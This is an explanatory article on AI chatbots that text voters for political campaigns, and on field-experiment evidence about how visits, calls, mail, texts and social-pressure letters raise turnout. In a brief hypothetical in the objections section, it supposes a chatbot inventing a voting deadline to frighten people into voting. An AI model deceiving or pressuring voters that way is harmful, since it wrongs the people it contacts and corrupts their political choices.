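# AI-driven civic mobilization: legitimate persuasion or manipulation?

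## What is civic mobilization, and what does AI add to it?

Civic mobilization means getting people to take a political action, such as voting, signing a petition or contacting an elected official. Parties, candidates, charities and churches do this by knocking on doors, phoning, sending letters and texting, which they have done on a much larger scale since 2020. In AI-driven mobilization, software does part of this work. In the form that spread through American campaigns in 2026, a chatbot holds text conversations with thousands of voters at once. Some people in the campaign business compare the chatbot to a tireless volunteer, while others think no campaign should use it.

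Most of the relevant research comes from the United States, which has the busiest election calendar in the world and keeps public records of who voted, though not how.

### Mobilization and persuasion

Mobilization changes who acts on their existing preferences, while persuasion changes what people believe or prefer by giving them reasons or information. *Why Voter Mobilization Matters* (2016), the opening chapter of a campaign handbook by the political scientists Donald Green and Alan Gerber, illustrates the difference with the Kansas State Board of Education. In 1998 a well-organized campaign used personal contact to bring hundreds of churchgoers to the polls in low-turnout Republican primaries. Conservatives gained a six-to-four majority, and the next year the board dropped evolution from the state's science standards. Moderates won the board back in 2000 and restored evolution to the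 standards. Different people turned up to vote in those years, and Green and Gerber suspect that very few Kansans changed their minds about evolution.

The handbook also works through an example in which a Republican runs for local office among 8,000 registered voters. The 2,000 registered Republicans favor her by 80% to 20%, and half of them usually vote. The other 6,000 favor her opponent by 67.5% to 32.5%, and a third of them usually vote. She is on course to lose by 1,550 votes to 1,450. She could tie by persuading 50 of her opponent's voters, because each one takes a vote from her opponent and adds one to her own total. If she relies on mobilization instead, she needs to turn out 100 of the 2,100 likely abstainers who prefer her, and she has to find out who they are. If she urges registered Republicans to vote without identifying her supporters, a fifth of the people she brings out will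 vote against her. Every 100 extra Republican voters then yield a net gain of 60 votes, so she needs 167 of them.

Some mobilizers encourage people to vote whatever their politics. In the California Votes Initiative, which ran from 2006 to 2008, nonpartisan groups tried to raise turnout among people who seldom voted. Others encourage only their own side, which is called selective mobilization. Gerber and Green (2016), in *Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization*, describe how the community group ACORN canvassed Phoenix in 2003 for a ballot measure on the future of the county hospital. Canvassers first identified sympathetic voters, then returned to urge them to vote. No party was on that ballot, but party campaigns follow the same procedure and can use nonpartisan language when they do. A message that says only "please vote on Tuesday" is partisan if the sender has first removed the other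 side's supporters from the list, and the recipient has no way to tell.

### How researchers measure an effect on turnout

The obvious method is to compare people whom a campaign contacted with people whom it did not. This gives the wrong answer, because campaigns tend to contact people who already vote. Gerber and Green set the problem out formally. Let *Y*₁ be a person's turnout if the campaign contacts them and *Y*₀ their turnout if it does not, and let *T* = 1 mark the people it actually contacted. Writing E for a group average, the simple comparison gives

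E(*Y*₁ | *T*=1) − E(*Y*₀ | *T*=0) = [E(*Y*₁ | *T*=1) − E(*Y*₀ | *T*=1)] + [E(*Y*₀ | *T*=1) − E(*Y*₀ | *T*=0)].

The first bracket is the true effect of contact on the people contacted. The second is selection bias, which is the gap in turnout between contacted and uncontacted people that would have existed even if the campaign had contacted no one. Surveys add another error because people misremember or exaggerate both their contact with campaigns and their voting, and those who overstate one tend to overstate the other.

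Random assignment removes the selection bias. Researchers randomly divide the voter file, the list of registered voters, into a treatment group, which the campaign tries to contact, and a control group, which it leaves alone. With enough people, the two groups would have voted at about the same rate if the campaign had contacted no one. After the election, the researchers check public records of who voted and compare the groups' turnout. In the 1920s, Harold Gosnell used official voting records to study mailings in Chicago, though it is unclear whether he assigned them at random. The modern series of experiments began with Gerber and Green's study in New Haven in 1998.

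One complication remains. Many people in the treatment group never answer the door or the phone, and researchers cannot just drop them from the analysis. People who have recently moved, or who are busy or away, are hard to reach and also less likely to vote, so the people who do answer are no longer comparable with the control group. Researchers therefore report two different quantities:

- The **effect per person targeted** is the difference in turnout between everyone assigned to be contacted and the control group. The technical name is the intent-to-treat effect, or ITT.
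- The **effect per person reached** is the effect on those who are contacted only if the campaign tries to contact them. The technical name is the complier average causal effect, or CACE.

The effect per person reached equals the effect per person targeted divided by the contact rate, which is the share of targeted people whom the campaign reaches. If a visit raises turnout by 3 percentage points among those reached, and canvassers reach 25% of their list, the effect per person targeted is 0.75 points. A campaign with 10,000 people on its list would gain about 75 voters. This calculation assumes that a knock has no effect on turnout when nobody answers the door.

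In a canvassing experiment in Brownsville, Texas, which Gerber and Green review, turnout was 33.3% in the control group and 34.9% in the treatment group, a difference of 1.6 points. Canvassers had reached only 22% of the people on their list, so the effect per person reached comes to about 7 points. Both figures are correct, but a campaign deciding how to spend its money needs the 1.6-point figure.

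Researchers can't observe whether someone read a letter or text, so they can usually report only the effect per person targeted. Published effects for visits and phone calls are traditionally per person reached. Mann and Haenschen, in *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, warn that readers who compare these figures directly will overrate visits and calls. Canvassers typically reach 25–30% of their targets, and volunteer phone banks about 10–12%.

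A tactic's effect also varies from one election to another. Election salience is the amount of public attention an election draws. Mann and Haenschen classify American general elections in even years, when seats in the House of Representatives are at stake, as high-salience, and all other elections as low-salience. They expect weaker effects when salience is high, because the people still staying at home are harder to mobilize and the control group hears from so many other campaigns that one more contact adds little. Individuals also differ in their voting propensity, the estimated probability that they would vote without any intervention. Campaigns can calculate it from the voting history in the voter file.

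### What a chatbot does in a texting campaign

Green and Gerber's handbook concludes from the experiments that, in general, the more personal the contact, the more it raises a person's chance of voting. Visits from volunteers work best, unhurried phone conversations also seem to work well, and recorded calls appear to do nothing. Personal contact is also the hardest kind to provide in quantity. A campaign can easily send a million texts, whether warm (to people who have agreed to hear from the sender) or cold (to people it has no relationship with), but it cannot easily talk to everyone who replies.

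Tom Carroll, the chief executive of the AI texting company Convos, described that difficulty in Campaigns & Elections' *Political SMS Solved Scale. But Not Replies*. One voter asks for a polling location, another disputes a policy, and a third wants the messages to stop but doesn't use the standard keyword. Staff can manage the first few replies, but then thousands arrive. His co-founder Andrew Missey made the sales pitch in *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach* (2026) that AI's value lies in the capacity to respond, not in producing more content.

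According to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, a client gives Convos the candidate's biography, platform, policies and events, and the company uses them to train an AI agent. A short opening text then introduces the sender and asks a question. In the Campaigns & Elections account, the agent sends this text too, but the Republican strategist Eric Wilson said in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that in almost all cases a human writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when somebody replies. Convos encourages clients to disclose the AI at the start, and some states require it.

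Products differ in how the chatbot presents itself. The Wisconsin messages described below came from a chatbot that identified itself as a "virtual assistant." IONCandidate, which the texting company Subtext launched with the AI firm aKillion in June 2026, replies in the candidate's voice and passes sensitive conversations to a human. It also adds every exchange to the person's voter file and uses the conversations to sort voters into audiences for later messages, so a question about property taxes also gives the campaign information about the voter's concerns. Missey says that after some rapport, a request to donate or volunteer feels like "a natural next step instead of a cold ask."

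AI may change mobilization in ways that don't involve chatbots. In UC Irvine's *New California platform uses AI to help campaigns better reach voters* (2026), the political scientist Michael Tesler said that campaigns' efforts to turn out voters should benefit if AI improves microtargeting, the use of online data to choose which voters to approach. Schneier on Security's *AI and Voter Engagement* describes a scenario in which supporters ask their own AI assistants to write to everyone in their address book, with each message drawing on years of correspondence with that friend. Unlike a campaign text, such a message would come from someone the recipient knows. The practice has grown in texting, however. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and by July 2026 had reached about half of its target of more than 100 for the year. In late October, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported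 on Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but was using chatbots to text voters.

### How many people reply

Nearly all the figures come from companies that sell the service. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that about 5–10% of people respond to texts, and that 10–20% of those go on to exchange ten or more. He also said his firm sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. That is well below the response rate he gave, but both could be true if the firm texts the same people repeatedly or if many replies just say "stop." Subtext advertises a peak response rate of 4.77%, and a rate of 2% in one campaign of nearly 71,000 texts. It says nearly 14% of those who "engaged" became donors and made 115 contributions. Fourteen percent of all who responded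 would be about 200 donors, which is more than the number of contributions, so "engaged" must mean something narrower than "responded."

The best-documented case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court election of April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a Democratic-aligned group, hired Convos to support the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reported that the group texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. By the group's own count, over 10,000 responded, or slightly under 1%. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* adds that the conversations took place in less than three weeks and that Convos trained the AI on Taylor's voting history, her policy positions and election details that voters asked about. Taylor's campaign said it could not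 control what outside groups did.

Although Carroll called the project a modern form of grassroots organizing, most of it was persuasion. One message asked whether the recipient had questions about Taylor's record "and why it matters," and offered answers "any time before you head to the polls on Tuesday." The message included a reminder of the date, but it was written as if the recipient already planned to vote, and it was meant to influence their choice. Because the AI drew only on material from Defend Our Courts, anyone who asked about the race got an advocate's answer.

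Taylor won by about 20 points, but that margin doesn't show whether the chatbot had any effect. The race counts as low-salience under Mann and Haenschen's rule, yet groups contacted voters heavily. America Votes, a progressive organization, reported that its coalition of 18 groups knocked on more than 90,000 doors, made over 220,000 calls, and sent over a million texts and 1.1 million pieces of mail. The Wisconsin figures also lack a control group. Green and Gerber warn against this sort of evidence in their handbook, citing a phone bank that boasted of reaching 10,000 voters on the day James Hahn was elected mayor of Los Angeles. Hahn won by 38,782 votes, but nobody knows how many votes he would have received without the calls.

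### The case for it, and the objections

AI's main attractions are speed and access. Carroll described his product to NPR as "the greatest volunteer you've ever had," one that replies within 30 seconds in any language. That could be very useful to someone who speaks little English and wants to know where to vote, and few local campaigns could staff such a service with people. Missey says that some voters write more when they know they are texting an AI, though he calls this evidence anecdotal.

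Some of the firmest objections come from rival texting firms, which have a commercial reason to make them. Josh Justice, the chief executive of Peerly, told NPR that he does not think using generative AI to communicate with voters is ethical. A disclaimer would make it "a lot better," he said, but would defeat the purpose. Missey's anecdote suggests otherwise, and an experiment could settle which of them is right about how voters respond. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which serves progressive groups, worries about false information and about users goading a chatbot into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. That risk is greater for a product that impersonates the candidate than for one that calls itself an assistant.

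Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, thinks texting can still raise turnout and that AI might help. But she would rather use AI to find new ways of reaching people than to "rescue channels that people already hate." Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who gets up to five political texts a day, told NPR that even if an AI offered her good information, she would have "no idea who's on the other side of that."

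These disputes mix up questions that need different kinds of evidence. Measuring how many people a chatbot brings to the polls requires experiments, not reply rates. If the number is tiny, the fear of swung elections and the hope of a larger electorate are both exaggerated. It also matters who those people are. Ten thousand extra voters drawn from people who rarely take part would change an electorate differently from ten thousand picked because they favor one candidate. Whether the chatbot's methods respect voters is a separate question. A chatbot that invented a deadline to frighten people into voting would wrong them even if none of them voted. It would be hard to object to one that only gave out correct polling places, however many people it brought to the polls.

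## How much do visits, calls, letters and texts raise turnout?

By the 1990s, American campaigns had largely replaced doorstep conversations with mail and phone calls, and turnout had been falling for three decades. To find out whether this shift had contributed to the decline, Gerber and Green ran a randomized experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, shortly before the November 1998 midterm election (*The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout*, 2000).

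J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials, summarizes the experiment in *The Effects of Canvassing, Phone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout*. The researchers left 10,800 of the 29,380 registered voters alone and assigned 7,369 to mail only, 2,686 to a visit only, 958 to a phone call only, and 7,567 to some combination. People in the mail groups got one to three mailings, starting 15 days before the election. The calls lasted about 30 seconds and came in the last three days. All the messages were nonpartisan, and the scripts for the three methods matched. Visitors and letters appealed to civic duty, the closeness of the race or neighborhood solidarity, and callers used the first two appeals. A difference in turnout would therefore reflect how the message arrived.

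Visits raised turnout by 8.7 percentage points among the people canvassers reached. Each mailing added about half a point, and calls had no detectable effect. Turnout did not differ significantly between people who heard different appeals.

The phone result, a five-point drop in turnout in the original paper, was disputed. Imai, in *Do Get-Out-the-Vote Calls Reduce Turnout?*, traced it to unintended departures from the experimental plan, and Gerber and Green revised their data and retracted the numbers. Imai's own analysis showed calls producing a large increase. In *Correction to Gerber and Green (2000), Replication of Disputed Findings*, Gerber and Green (2005) argued that his analysis also contained errors and that their main findings held after they repaired the data. They also repeated the experiment and again found that brief calls did not raise turnout. The 8.7-point figure for visits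 comes from the original paper, though, and later experiments have produced a lower average.

### Estimates from 240 experiments

Mann and Haenschen reanalyzed 240 American experiments that Green and Gerber had collected for the 2019 edition of their handbook, and separated those in high-salience elections from the rest. The table gives the average effects in percentage points. For visits and calls, the last two columns show the effect per person reached multiplied by the contact rates that Mann and Haenschen consider realistic. For mail and texts, the table gives only the effect per person targeted.

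| Tactic | Per person reached, low salience | Per person reached, high salience | Contact rate | Per person targeted, low salience | Per person targeted, high salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassing | 4.58 | 3.05 | 25–30% | 1.15–1.37 | 0.76–0.92 |
| Volunteer calls | 3.62 | 2.28 | 10–12% | 0.36–0.43 | 0.23–0.27 |
| Paid calls | 1.66 | 0.74 | 6% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary mail | – | – | – | 0.46 | 0.28 |
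| Cold texts | – | – | – | 0.58 | 0.22 |

In high-salience elections, a visit raises turnout among people reached by about 14 times as much as a cold text does among everyone targeted. When both effects are averaged over everyone targeted, the visit's effect is about four times as large. By this measure, volunteer calls do about as well as cold texts in high-salience elections, and paid calls do much worse than either. A campaign that texted a million people before a midterm would gain roughly 2,200 voters, while one that knocked on the doors of a million people would gain between 7,600 and 9,200.

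The table leaves out three tactics. Mail that uses social pressure has several times the effect of ordinary mail. Warm texts raise turnout by an average of 0.68 points in high-salience elections, but that average depends heavily on two or three experiments and has a wide margin of error. Recorded calls are harder to judge. The handbook concluded that they do nothing, but five experiments in low-salience elections found an average effect of 0.58 points. Kling and Stratmann imitated a targeted, partisan campaign in the 2014 midterms and found that recorded calls produced three extra votes per thousand people called. That is about the same as ordinary mail, so the handbook probably understated their effect.

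More recent programs have had results close to those in the table. The Movement Cooperative's *Optimizing Two Waves of People Powered Postcards* (2023) reported that postcards raised turnout by 0.23 points in six competitive states in the 2022 midterms. Vote Forward's *2025 Results* (2026) estimated that volunteers' letters raised turnout in a Pennsylvania Supreme Court election by 0.3 to 0.5 points. The letters also included links and codes for requesting more information, which some voters used. Vote Forward had no group that received the same letter without this option, so it could not tell whether the chance to reply made any difference, which a campaign considering a chatbot would want to know.

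### Why effects shrink in busy elections

All five tactics in the table have smaller effects in high-salience elections. Taken alone, some of these drops could be due to chance. For canvassing, the 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from 2.97 to 6.18 points in low-salience elections and from 1.20 to 4.90 in high-salience ones, so the two overlap a good deal. The drops for paid calls and cold texts are clearer. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because all five effects change in the same direction.

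Mann and Haenschen had expected this, since other campaigns are already contacting the control group and the remaining nonvoters are harder to mobilize. These nonvoters tend to be less interested in politics, know less about it, and feel less of a duty to vote, and a text is unlikely to change any of that.

Experiments with repeated contacts have also found diminishing returns, so a voter's thirteenth contact before a midterm should raise turnout less than the first. Mann and Haenschen calculate that a campaign that plans for a high-salience election using average effects from all elections will gain 19% to 40% fewer extra votes than it expected.

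### Why contact rates matter so much

Falling contact rates have reduced the advantage of personal contact. The contact rate for professional phone centers fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. If a paid call raises turnout by 0.74 percentage points among those who pick up, a campaign would have gained about 27 votes for every 10,000 people on its list in 1997, but only about four in 2018.

Mann and Haenschen take these two rates from a Pew Research Center report on telephone surveys. Some people who refuse to answer a survey might listen to a 30-second reminder, so campaigns may do somewhat better than 6%. But pressing callers to reach more people tends to backfire, because the calls get worse. Canvassers face a similar problem, and many of the canvassing experiments are old. If fewer people open the door today than during those experiments, or if those who do are less willing to talk, the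 table overstates the effect of a visit.

Texts avoid much of this difficulty because they arrive without anyone having to answer a door or a phone. This makes them attractive despite their small effect. The best evidence on them comes from very large experiments, because a true effect of a quarter of a percentage point is too small to detect in a sample of a few thousand people.

### Seven million Americans and a text message

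In the largest published experiment on texting voters, the nonprofit Vote.org sent texts during the 2018 midterms. The results appeared in the journal *Political Behavior* in 2026. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* reported that the experiment covered about 7.1 million people in more than two dozen states, more people than all other published texting experiments combined. Turnout was 0.25 percentage points higher among those assigned to receive texts, or 2.5 extra voters per thousand.

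VoteAmerica's *We sent 25 million "cold" text messages and ran 16 different RCTs* summarizes the program's own evaluations. More than a thousand paid workers sent the texts. The program concentrated on people of color and unmarried women, so its results are not an average for all Americans. The evaluators estimate that the texts raised in-person voting by 0.26 percentage points, or 17,586 extra voters, at a cost of about $86 each. The estimate rises to 0.42 points if they exclude doubtful phone numbers and the texts that promoted only early voting. Excluding doubtful numbers is reasonable, since a text sent to a wrong number can't mobilize the intended voter. But the early-voting texts were excluded because they failed, so the higher estimate overstates what Vote.org achieved.

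Vote.org's standard message was a series of three texts. The first two gave the date and invited people to join millions of others in voting, and the third gave the address of their polling place. The researchers tested it against several alternatives:

- A message asking people to get their friends and family to vote raised turnout by 0.22 points, against 0.10 for the standard message. In states that mail every voter a ballot, the figures were 0.5 and 0.1.
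- A reminder that voting records are public raised turnout by 0.50 points. A message saying that the recipient's vote could influence the election added 0.26, and the standard message 0.11.
- Naming the candidates for governor, or offering a digital "I Voted" sticker, did no better than the standard message.
- Asking people to put the election in their phone's calendar had no significant effect.

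These comparisons hold only within each test. The same standard message raised turnout by 0.10 percentage points in one test and 0.50 in another, presumably because the tests covered different states and people. Comparing the best figures from different tests would therefore confuse differences between voters with differences between messages. With so many tests, a few messages will also look good by luck. The friends-and-family message did well twice, so its success is less likely to be luck. The public-records message also did best among people who had requested mail ballots, but it was no better than the standard text in a Mississippi runoff a few weeks later.

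In 13 states where many people vote early in person, texts that promoted only early voting got people to vote sooner but did not increase turnout. Texts about Election Day raised turnout by 0.28 percentage points, and adding early-voting messages to them made no significant difference. In four other states, one or two late texts saying when and where to vote raised turnout by 0.41 points, at about $27 per extra vote.

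A second text can raise turnout much less than the first. In a December 2018 runoff in Georgia, one text raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points and two raised it by 0.57. The first text cost about $23 per extra vote. The second added only 0.18 points, at about $47 per extra vote, so the $30 average for the pair understates the cost of the votes gained by sending a second text.

### Text messages in the Nordic countries

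Nordic researchers have run several experiments on texting, and their results vary widely:

- In Denmark, Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues (2016), in *Moving the Campaign From the Front Door To the Front Pocket*, combined four experiments with more than 300,000 voters. The effects ranged from 0.33 to 1.82 points, with a pooled estimate of 0.74.
- In Finland, Hirvonen, Lassander and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Mobilized to Vote by Short Text Messages?*, texted voters aged 18 to 29 before the county elections of January 2022. Turnout in the control group was 30.9%, and the texts raised it by 0.9 points.
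- In Sweden, Lindgren, Nyman and Oskarsson, in *Examining Voting Spillover Effects of Text Message Reminders*, texted 250,000 people before the European Parliament election of 2019 and compared them with almost three million others. The effect was 0.3 points, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.48.

All these figures are per person targeted. The Swedish effect is close to the American one, and the Finnish effect is three times as large.

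Publication bias probably explains some of the variation. Lindgren and colleagues calculate that earlier texting experiments, including the American ones, averaged about 0.8 points, and their own interval for Sweden rules out an effect much above 0.4 points. They had expected a result at the low end. Most of the earlier experiments were much smaller, and when small experiments find large effects, it is partly by chance. If researchers and journals favor those results, the published average will be too high. The Swedish researchers had also committed to an analysis plan before they saw the turnout data, which many earlier researchers had not done.

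But the experiments also covered different people in different elections. The Swedish sample included everyone from 18 to 75 who had a single cellphone number, and national turnout was 55.3%. The Finnish sample consisted of young people, fewer than a third of whom would have voted without a text. The Finnish county elections were the first of their kind and attracted little interest. In Finland, more people were available to mobilize, and fewer of them were likely to have heard about the election from somebody else.

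Novelty may have helped too. Hirvonen and colleagues knew of no earlier campaign in Finland that had used texts to mobilize voters, so recipients were not deleting several such messages a day, as some Americans do. The best evidence that novelty matters comes from letters. Before the 2025 Wisconsin Supreme Court election, Vote Forward wrote to some people who had received its letters in 2024 and to others it had targeted that year but not written to. The letters in its political campaign were highly effective with the second group, but neither raised nor lowered turnout among people who had received one before. Vote Forward calls this result preliminary. If the same is true of texts, a chatbot program that does well in its first election could do worse in its second, and the effect of each text could fall further as more campaigns buy the service.

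Wording seems to have mattered less in Denmark than in the United States. Bhatti and colleagues found that different messages generally had similar effects and that sending more than one added nothing. In one experiment, texts sent before Election Day worked better than those sent on the day.

A text can also affect people who never received it, because members of a household often talk about an election or go to vote together. Earlier studies of various methods found that the effect on others at home was 30% to 60% of the direct effect. Hirvonen and colleagues put the figure in Finland at more than 100%, so counting only the recipients would miss over half the gain. In Sweden the estimate was about half the direct effect, but it was too imprecise to rule out zero. Coworkers were unaffected. These results vary too much to justify adding a fixed amount for households when estimating the effect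 of a texting program.

### Texts from friends

In *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting*, Schein, Vafa and colleagues studied people who used an app called Outvote to text their own contacts before the 2018 midterms. They estimate that a text from a friend raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points among those reached. That is close to the original New Haven figure for a visit, and far above what organizations have achieved with cold texts.

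To keep the experiment unobtrusive, the researchers had each user list the people they wanted to contact. The app then took the user through the list and randomly skipped each person with a probability of 5%. The people skipped formed the control group. If the researchers had told users whom to text, users would have written to former boyfriends and bosses, and the texts would no longer have been normal messages between friends.

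This kept the texts natural but made the data messy. Users often gave up before reaching the end of a long list, so many people in the treatment group got no text. Other users noticed that the app had skipped someone and texted that person anyway. The app also might match someone to the wrong voter if a phone listed her only as "Alice." Schein and colleagues therefore narrowed the analysis from 195,118 people to the 27,464 whose records they trusted and who were among the first 103 on a list.

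In this group, turnout was 78.88% among people assigned to receive a text and 75.86% among those assigned to be skipped, a difference of 3.02 points. About 42.7% of the first group actually received a text, and so did 17.3% of the second. The effect per person reached is therefore

3.02 ÷ (0.427 − 0.173) ≈ 11.9 points.

The researchers calculated the effect per person reached by dividing the effect per person targeted by the difference between the two groups' contact rates, because some of the control group also got a text. After adjusting for 85 characteristics such as age and past voting, they estimated that turnout rose by 2.1 percentage points per person targeted and 8.3 points per person reached (confidence interval 1.2 to 15.3).

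That interval is wide because the control group had only 1,454 people. In a group that size, the unadjusted gap of three points amounts to 44 voters. The effect was close to zero in the data the researchers set aside because of poor matching. They expected this, because wrong records hide real effects, but it means the large estimate depends on which records they chose to trust. I would be surprised if the true figure were as high as 8.3 points. But even the bottom of the interval is several times the effect of a cold text, so friends probably have a real advantage.

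About 98% of the messages were the app's default text or a slight variation on it, so the wording can't explain that advantage. Recipients were mostly responding to the sender, or to the feeling that someone they knew was counting on them. An AI that writes better messages for an organization would provide neither. AI assistants that write to their owners' friends might, but Outvote's users chose whom to text and pressed "send" themselves, and a friend might care less about a message that took no effort. The method is also hard to expand. About 5,000 users sent 132,000 texts over three months, while Vote.org's paid workers sent 25 million.

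### Gaps in the record, and the effect of a whole campaign

Only 40 of the 240 experiments that Mann and Haenschen analyzed took place in presidential years, including eight on canvassing and four on cold texts. Researchers prefer less prominent elections because effects are larger there and can be detected with smaller samples. Campaigns are also less willing to leave a control group uncontacted when the stakes are high. In the presidential-year experiments on mail, the average effect on turnout was 0.05 percentage points, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.33. Mann and Haenschen suspect that all the estimates for presidential years are too high.

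Unpublished results can bias the published averages in either direction. Academics struggle to publish experiments that find no effect, which pushes the averages up. Campaign organizations also hide their failures, but they have a reason to keep their most effective methods from competitors, which pushes the averages down. Nobody knows which bias is larger. The evidence on American texting also comes from a small group of researchers. Mann and Haenschen wrote most of the evaluations of the Vote.org program, and Haenschen is an author of the 2026 study, so independent teams have checked the results less often than the number of reports might suggest.

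The political scientists Ryan Enos and Anthony Fowler estimated that the 2012 presidential campaign as a whole raised turnout by 7 to 8 points in the states it targeted. That is more than 30 times the effect of a cold text in a high-salience election. The campaigns did not choose those states at random, so the estimate needs stronger assumptions than an experiment does. It is still compatible with the small effects in the table, because people in those states heard from campaigns many times, by several methods, and also saw the advertising and talked to neighbors whom canvassers had visited.

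A company selling AI texts could not use the 7 or 8 points to forecast its product's effect, because in a battleground state its messages would come on top of all this. The relevant figure is the fraction of a point that one more text adds.

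## What happens when a message adds social or psychological pressure?

In New Haven, it made no detectable difference whether a message appealed to duty, a close race or neighborhood solidarity. Social pressure is the clearest exception to this pattern. It means telling people that others know, or will learn, whether they voted, and a campaign needs only the voter file to apply it.

The idea of pressuring people to vote is much older than the research on it. In 1924 Gosnell mailed Chicagoans cartoons that mocked nonvoters as "slackers," and Italy used to post nonvoters' names outside town halls. But there was reason to expect such pressure to fail, because psychologists had found that people told not to litter littered more than people told nothing.

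### Four letters in Michigan

Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, tested the idea before Michigan's primary of August 2006. They divided 180,002 households at random, left 99,999 of them alone, and sent each of the others one of four letters 11 days before the election. About 20,000 households got each letter. All four said "DO YOUR CIVIC DUTY—VOTE!" and differed in what they added:

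- The Civic Duty letter added only a reminder of the recipient's rights and responsibilities as a citizen.
- The Hawthorne letter, named after the tendency of people to behave differently when observed, announced "YOU ARE BEING STUDIED!" It said that researchers would check public records, but promised that they would not contact anyone or disclose who had voted.
- The Self letter listed everyone registered in the household and showed whether each had voted in the primary and general elections of 2004. It said that the senders intended to mail an updated chart after the coming primary.
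- The Neighbors letter did the same for people living nearby as well, so recipients could expect their neighbors to see whether they had voted.

| Letter | Turnout | Difference from control, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 29.7% | – |
| Civic Duty | 31.5% | 1.8 |
| Hawthorne | 32.2% | 2.5 |
| Self | 34.5% | 4.9 |
| Neighbors | 37.8% | 8.1 |

These are effects per person targeted, so the Neighbors letter raised turnout about as much as a visit does among the people canvassers reach. The letter cost 30 cents to print and mail, or $1.93 per extra vote, compared with about $20 for a typical canvassing campaign. According to J-PAL's *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*, households that received the letter were still more likely to vote in three later elections, through the August 2008 primary, but not in that November's presidential election.

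The sample was far from representative of Michigan. The researchers left out anyone who had not voted in November 2004, blocks with many apartments, and households likely to vote absentee. They also used race, sex, age and other factors to predict which households would choose the Democratic primary, which had few contests, and dropped most of them. Turnout in the control group was far higher than the statewide rate of 17.7% among registered voters.

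### Duty, observation and exposure

The researchers started from a standard model in which a person votes if

*pB* + *D* > *C*.

Here *B* is the benefit to the person if their side wins, *p* is the chance that their vote decides the election, *C* is the cost of voting in time and effort, and *D* is the satisfaction of voting for its own sake. In a large electorate *p* is nearly zero, so the decision comes down to *D* and *C*. Gerber and colleagues split *D* into the inner satisfaction of doing one's duty, *D*ᵢ, and an outer part that depends on π, the perceived chance that others will find out. A person then votes if

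*pB* + β₁*D*ᵢ + απ + β₃π*D*ᵢ > *C*.

The constant β₁ is the weight of inner satisfaction, and α measures how much the person cares about being seen to vote. The last term lets the two motives interact. If β₃ is negative, being watched weakens the sense of duty, and a threatening letter could even keep a dutiful citizen from voting.

To check for this, the researchers used past voting as a stand-in for a sense of duty. They found that the letters had about the same underlying effect on frequent and infrequent voters, after allowing for the fact that people almost certain to vote can't become much more likely to do so. This suggests that β₃ is close to zero. But past voting is a rough measure of duty, since some people vote often because they enjoy politics.

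Each letter built on the one before, so the differences in turnout between them roughly measure the effect of each addition. The appeal to duty raised turnout by 1.8 points, though some of that may have come from simply learning that there was an election. Being observed by researchers added 0.7 points, seeing the household's voting record added 2.3, and revealing that record to the neighbors added 3.3. Disclosing voting records therefore accounted for more than two-thirds of the Neighbors letter's effect.

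It is less clear why the Self letter worked so much better than the Hawthorne letter. It let people at the same address see each other's records, but it also showed each person their own record and said it would be checked again. Similar letters have since worked on people in single-person households, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on others at home seeing the record. The recipient's own record does seem to matter. *Social Pressure, Descriptive Norms, And Voter Mobilization* (Panagopoulos, Larimer and Condon, 2014) compared letters about the recipient's own voting, about turnout in the community, and about both. Only letters that included the recipient's own record got more people to vote.

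### Smaller effects in other elections

In Mann and Haenschen's reanalysis, social-pressure mail raised turnout by an average of 2.45 percentage points across 15 experiments in low-salience elections (confidence interval 1.67 to 3.23) and 1.38 points across five in high-salience elections (0.31 to 2.45). Both averages are about five times the corresponding averages for ordinary mail. To do as well in a high-salience election, canvassers would have to reach more than 45% of the people on their list, far more than they usually do. But results varied widely between experiments, and only one of the 20 took place in a presidential year.

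The closest repeat of the Neighbors letter came in June 2012, when Wisconsin voted on whether to recall its Republican governor, Scott Walker. *Social Pressure and Voting* (Rogers, Green and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with a progressive group that targeted 664,020 likely supporters of Walker's opponent and kept 5% as a control group. The letters raised turnout by 1.0 percentage point, at $52 per extra vote. A June recall would count as low-salience under Mann and Haenschen's rule, but the campaign was the most expensive in Wisconsin's history, and 65.4% of the control group voted.

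Part of the drop from 8.1 points to 1.0 came from the group's choice of recipients. About 42% of them had more than a 90% chance of voting anyway, and the letters had almost no effect on people above 80%. Among those with a 40–60% chance, turnout rose by 3.6 points. That is still less than half the Michigan figure, so the busier election probably mattered too. The Wisconsin letters also left out the promise of an updated chart and warned only that public records would show who had voted.

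A larger test used a milder letter. In the 2014 midterms, the nonpartisan Voter Participation Center sent people "report cards" showing whether they had voted in each of the last four general elections, with a graph comparing their record to the median in their state. The center rated them below average, average or above average, and told them it would be monitoring whether they voted. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016), in *The Generalizability of Social Pressure Effects on Turnout Across High-Salience Electoral Contexts*, analyzed 1.96 million people in 17 states. They had to discard larger households because the center had made mistakes in randomly assigning them.

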